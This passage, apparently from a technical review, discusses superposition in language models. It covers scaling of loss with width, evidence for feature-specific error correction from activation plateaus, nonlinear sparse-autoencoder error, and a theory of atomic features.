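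With weak superposition, the network stored roughly the d most common features and ignored the rest, so its error depended on how often the ignored features occurred. If a feature's frequency falls as 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the error falls with width d as 1/d^(α−1). With strong superposition, the network stored every feature and the error came from overlaps between them. This error fell roughly as 1/d for three very different frequency patterns, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. This follows from the Welch bound, which keeps the average squared overlap from being much below 1/d. The error also grew in proportion to the number of active features, k, so it scaled as k/d, like the variance in the noise law.

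To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. A model's output matrix holds one vector for each of its 50,000 or more tokens, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token had a zero vector, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the models' prediction loss on four collections of text with

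loss = C/d^a + constant

and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. By this fit, doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on width.

Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so weak superposition predicts an exponent near 0, meaning that extra width would hardly help. Strong superposition predicts an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. This is about two standard errors below 1, but far closer to 1 than to 0.

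The overlaps are weaker evidence. Tokens outnumber dimensions by design, so their vectors must overlap, and random vectors would also give a mean squared overlap of 1/d. Liu and colleagues call the overlap data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. Their loss formula has 18 adjustable numbers, 16 of which are separate constants for each combination of model family and text collection. Wider models are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues explain the result by assuming that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory in which loss falls as 1/width for a different reason, because many parameters do the same noisy task and their errors average out.

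Most importantly for the defence, superposition of tokens in the output layer does not establish superposition of concepts in the middle layers, where researchers usually probe and steer. A model could superpose tokens in its output matrix and still have more than enough dimensions for the concepts in a middle layer.

In the small networks, only about d²/2 features received directions with small overlaps. The rarer features overlapped far more with one another, in some cases almost completely. Geometry doesn't require this, because exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions exist. Training apparently favoured the common features. If the same happens in language models, defenders who rely on the √(k/d) noise law could greatly underestimate the interference in a probe for a very rare concept, mostly on texts that contain other rare concepts.

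### Why computing requires error correction

Interference is a bigger problem for a network that computes with its features than for one that only stores them. At width 4,096, with 100 active features, a typical reading has an error of 0.16. If each of 30 layers added independent noise of that size and nothing removed it, the error would reach 0.86, almost as large as a feature of strength 1. The theory of Hänni and colleagues therefore requires layers to suppress interference while keeping the signal.

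A neuron that responds only to readings above 0.5 ignores a reading of 0.16 and passes on a reading of 1. This filtering makes a network sensitive to some directions and not to others. Pushing the activations one unit along the "French" direction raises the French reading by 1, which gets through. A push of the same length in a random direction raises each reading by only about 0.016, so nothing gets through.

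*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether language models behave like this. Its main experiments use Gemma-2-9B.

1. They took the activation vector at layer 2 for the last token of a short piece of web text.
2. They rotated it towards a chosen direction by a small angle, keeping its length fixed.
3. They ran the rest of the model and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 texts.
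4. They increased the angle until this movement crossed a threshold, which they set at half the largest movement that the weaker of two directions could cause alone.
5. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions.

Small rotations have almost no effect, a pattern that researchers call an activation plateau. The experiment measures where the plateau ends. Let u be the amount of the first direction in a mixture, as a fraction of the amount that ends the plateau when used alone, and let v be the same for the second direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

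uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the points form a circle, and a mixture needs the same total length as either direction alone. If p is larger, a mixture needs a greater total length, which distinguishes the pure directions from mixtures. For an equal mixture, the total length is 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

| p | Extra length that an equal mixture needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 3.4 | 15% |
| Infinite | 41% |

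The null value is 2 because a response that depends on a weighted sum of squares can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions. Any such response can be written as a d × d matrix, which has at most d independent directions of sensitivity. If some features matter more than others, mixtures of the strong ones will also move the model more than the weakest pure feature does. A network with more features than dimensions therefore can't respond more strongly to every feature than to mixtures of them unless p is above 2.

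### What the exponents show

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of direction that might be features with three kinds that should not be. The contrastive directions came from matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. MELBO is an algorithm that searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers.

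| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Average difference between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

Differences between random texts are the strictest control, because they have the same statistical spread as contrastive directions and differ only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive result held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held when the researchers changed the layers, threshold, source of the texts or measure of movement, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily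 from about 2.4 to 2.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to a small network that removes noise from its input, with 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many known features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was between 2.3 and 2.6. Error correction in language models could therefore be stronger than the measured value of 2.3 suggests, if the researchers measured it along slightly wrong directions. They built the toy network from random weights and tuned only two numbers, so it does not model how training produces error correction. The test shows that the method detects error correction when it is present, but not that p stays at 2 when it is absent.

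Several other mechanisms could raise p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that activations may lie on a curved surface and that later layers push small departures back onto it. Plateaus might also be a general kind of learned robustness. In preliminary work, they searched for directions that maximise p and found some with high values that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p above 2 seems necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

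A purely quadratic response can also produce p above 2 for a single pair. If the changes that two directions cause in later layers partly cancel, with a cosine similarity of c, the plateau ends where u² + v² + 2cuv = 1. With c = −0.09, an equal mixture needs about 5 per cent more length, the same as when p is 2.3. The fits used only positive amounts of both directions, so the size of the mixture's effect alone can't distinguish this cancellation from error correction. Reversing one direction would flip the sign of c and bring p below 2, whereas error correction would keep it above 2. Cancellation could explain the medians in the table only if it occurred in most concept pairs but not in random differences.

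These results don't show how many features the network has. A network with fewer features than dimensions could also pass each feature through its own threshold, which would make that feature's direction special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions, far fewer than the layer's width. Their results fit computation in superposition, but they would be more decisive if p stayed above 2 for a set of more than d directions.

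### Whether error correction helps the defence

Error correction supports one part of the interference defence, the claim that a model uses a feature no linear probe can read. For this to be true, later layers must filter out the interference, and an exponent above 2 is a sign that something like this happens.

Correction also leaves less interference for the defence to rely on, because noise can no longer build up over many layers until it drowns the signal. Only cross-talk between the features that the layer currently holds remains, typically of size √(k/d). A probe still picks this up, because it reads the raw activations before the next layer filters them. But a single neuron, as explained earlier, detects a feature no better than a linear classifier. The defence therefore needs groups of neurons that together recover a feature none of them can detect alone.

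The problem is greater for steering. At a strength of 1, a threshold would remove packing noise before it reached the output, so any remaining side effects must be large or lie along directions to which the model is sensitive. Consistent with this, Ong and colleagues found that steering in random directions changed behaviour very little. But they also found that side effects grew almost in proportion to steering strength, which a threshold would not produce. They steered with stronger vectors and scored the model's answers, so both results could be right, but a defender can't assume that plateaus protect a model at the strengths used in practice.

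### What sparse autoencoders find and miss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the existing evidence for superposition as indirect, and the main example they give is the success of sparse autoencoders at finding interpretable directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn an autoencoder's output into a count. They calculate each feature's share of the total activation, qᵢ, and define the effective number of features as

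F = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because one feature dominates. The layer is in superposition if F exceeds its number of neurons. In toy models, F had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, F was about one feature per neuron or fewer, so the measure doesn't indicate superposition in every network.

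The number of directions counted in a language model depends on the quality of the autoencoder used to find them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Good scores therefore don't guarantee that the directions are the model's own, and a count based on the wrong directions can lead researchers to infer superposition where there is none.

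The part of an activation that autoencoders fail to rebuild bears more directly on the dispute. Defenders of linearity expect it to consist of linear features that the autoencoder has not learned, while critics expect some nonlinear encoding. In the test by Gurnee mentioned earlier, this missing part affected a model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. But in follow-up work, the extra effect disappeared when researchers compared the missing part with the difference between two random activations instead of a random direction.

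Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear map can predict a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error from the original activations. If the autoencoder has missed a feature, a linear map should be able to estimate the feature's value and multiply it by the feature's direction. They fitted such maps on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on 97,000 others. The maps explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. Another linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

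The linearly predictable half of the error shrinks as autoencoders get larger, as it should if they are learning more of the missing features. The other half, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers when they held the number of active directions fixed. This suggests that larger autoencoders alone won't account for it. When they trained new autoencoders on each half, the one for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linearly predictable half, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. Both halves affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a defender of linear representation claims can't dismiss the nonlinear half as harmless.

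Nonlinear error can occur even when features are encoded linearly. Suppose an autoencoder outputs zero for any feature weaker than 0.5. When a linearly represented feature has strength 0.4, all of it is missing from the reconstruction, and when it has strength 0.8, none of it is. No linear map can reproduce that jump, so the error is nonlinear.

Interference in the autoencoder's reading step could cause the same kind of error. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the learned directions and replacing the reading step with a sparse decoder. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the autoencoder learned the right directions, then interference in the reading step is not the main cause. If it learned the wrong ones, better decoding could not have helped, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found with known features.

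### A theory of atomic features

Much of this evidence depends on whether a model has a definite set of features for autoencoders to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that it does if a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis holds. They assume that every activation is a weighted sum of at most K of M fixed directions, that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out, and that every set of K features occurs together with enough variety in their strengths.

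Under these assumptions, any other list of directions that meets the same conditions and reproduces every activation exactly must use at least K directions on some input. If the list has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K on some input. If it has the same M and K, it contains the same directions, and only their order can differ. For example, if a model has a million features and at most 100 are active at once, a list of 900,000 directions would have to use at least 200 of them on some input.

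Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for both would shorten the dictionary, but describing a tree on its own would take that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words are more efficient once the two can appear apart.

The theorem answers the earlier objection that any layer is trivially linear if its neurons' values count as features. Describing one activation in terms of neurons takes thousands of them, so neurons don't provide an alternative sparse description. If the hypothesis is true, the data determine which features the defender means.

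The theorem doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, so Peng and colleagues derive predictions from it. They prove that an autoencoder too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones, if it allows the right number of active directions. The guarantee is loose. If feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^1.5, it covers a number of features of the order of 50 in an autoencoder with 131,072 directions, although simulations recover far more. Three predictions follow:

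- Features in a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share features that are common in both.
- Large enough autoencoders should recover both broad features, such as "food", and narrow ones, such as "potatoes".

They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, one from Google with width 3,072 and one from Nvidia with width 4,096. In both, about 70 per cent of the directions in an autoencoder of size 4,096 had a close match in all five larger ones, up to size 131,072. A match required a cosine similarity of 0.7, about 40 times what random directions typically give. Autoencoders trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for the main directions of variation in the same data. The two largest autoencoders recovered broad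 and narrow features best.

These matches show that the training method settles on similar directions, but two autoencoders could also both learn the same mixture of features. Between the two models, about 11,000 features in their largest autoencoders were active on nearly the same texts, far more than either model has dimensions. This is probably the best count-based evidence for superposition, although frequent combinations of a smaller set of features, such as "French food", could also appear in both models.

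Peng and colleagues argue that small autoencoders learn "molecules", directions that mix several true features. In one autoencoder, a single direction responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while a larger autoencoder separated the three. Mixtures that share a component overlap even if the true features do not. The median cosine similarity between directions that detect the first letters of a word was 0.144 in an autoencoder with about 32,000 directions and 0.008 in one with 131,072.

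A defender who relied on the smaller autoencoder's overlaps would expect each of these features to cause about eight times as much interference as random packing would, but the larger autoencoder suggests that most of this interference doesn't exist. The same could apply to the overlapping pairs that Gong and colleagues found with autoencoders close in size to the smaller one, and repeating their measurement with larger autoencoders would test this. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the internal layers of language models. Their results so far cover only the final vectors of embedding models, whereas most disputes about interference concern activations midway through a language model.
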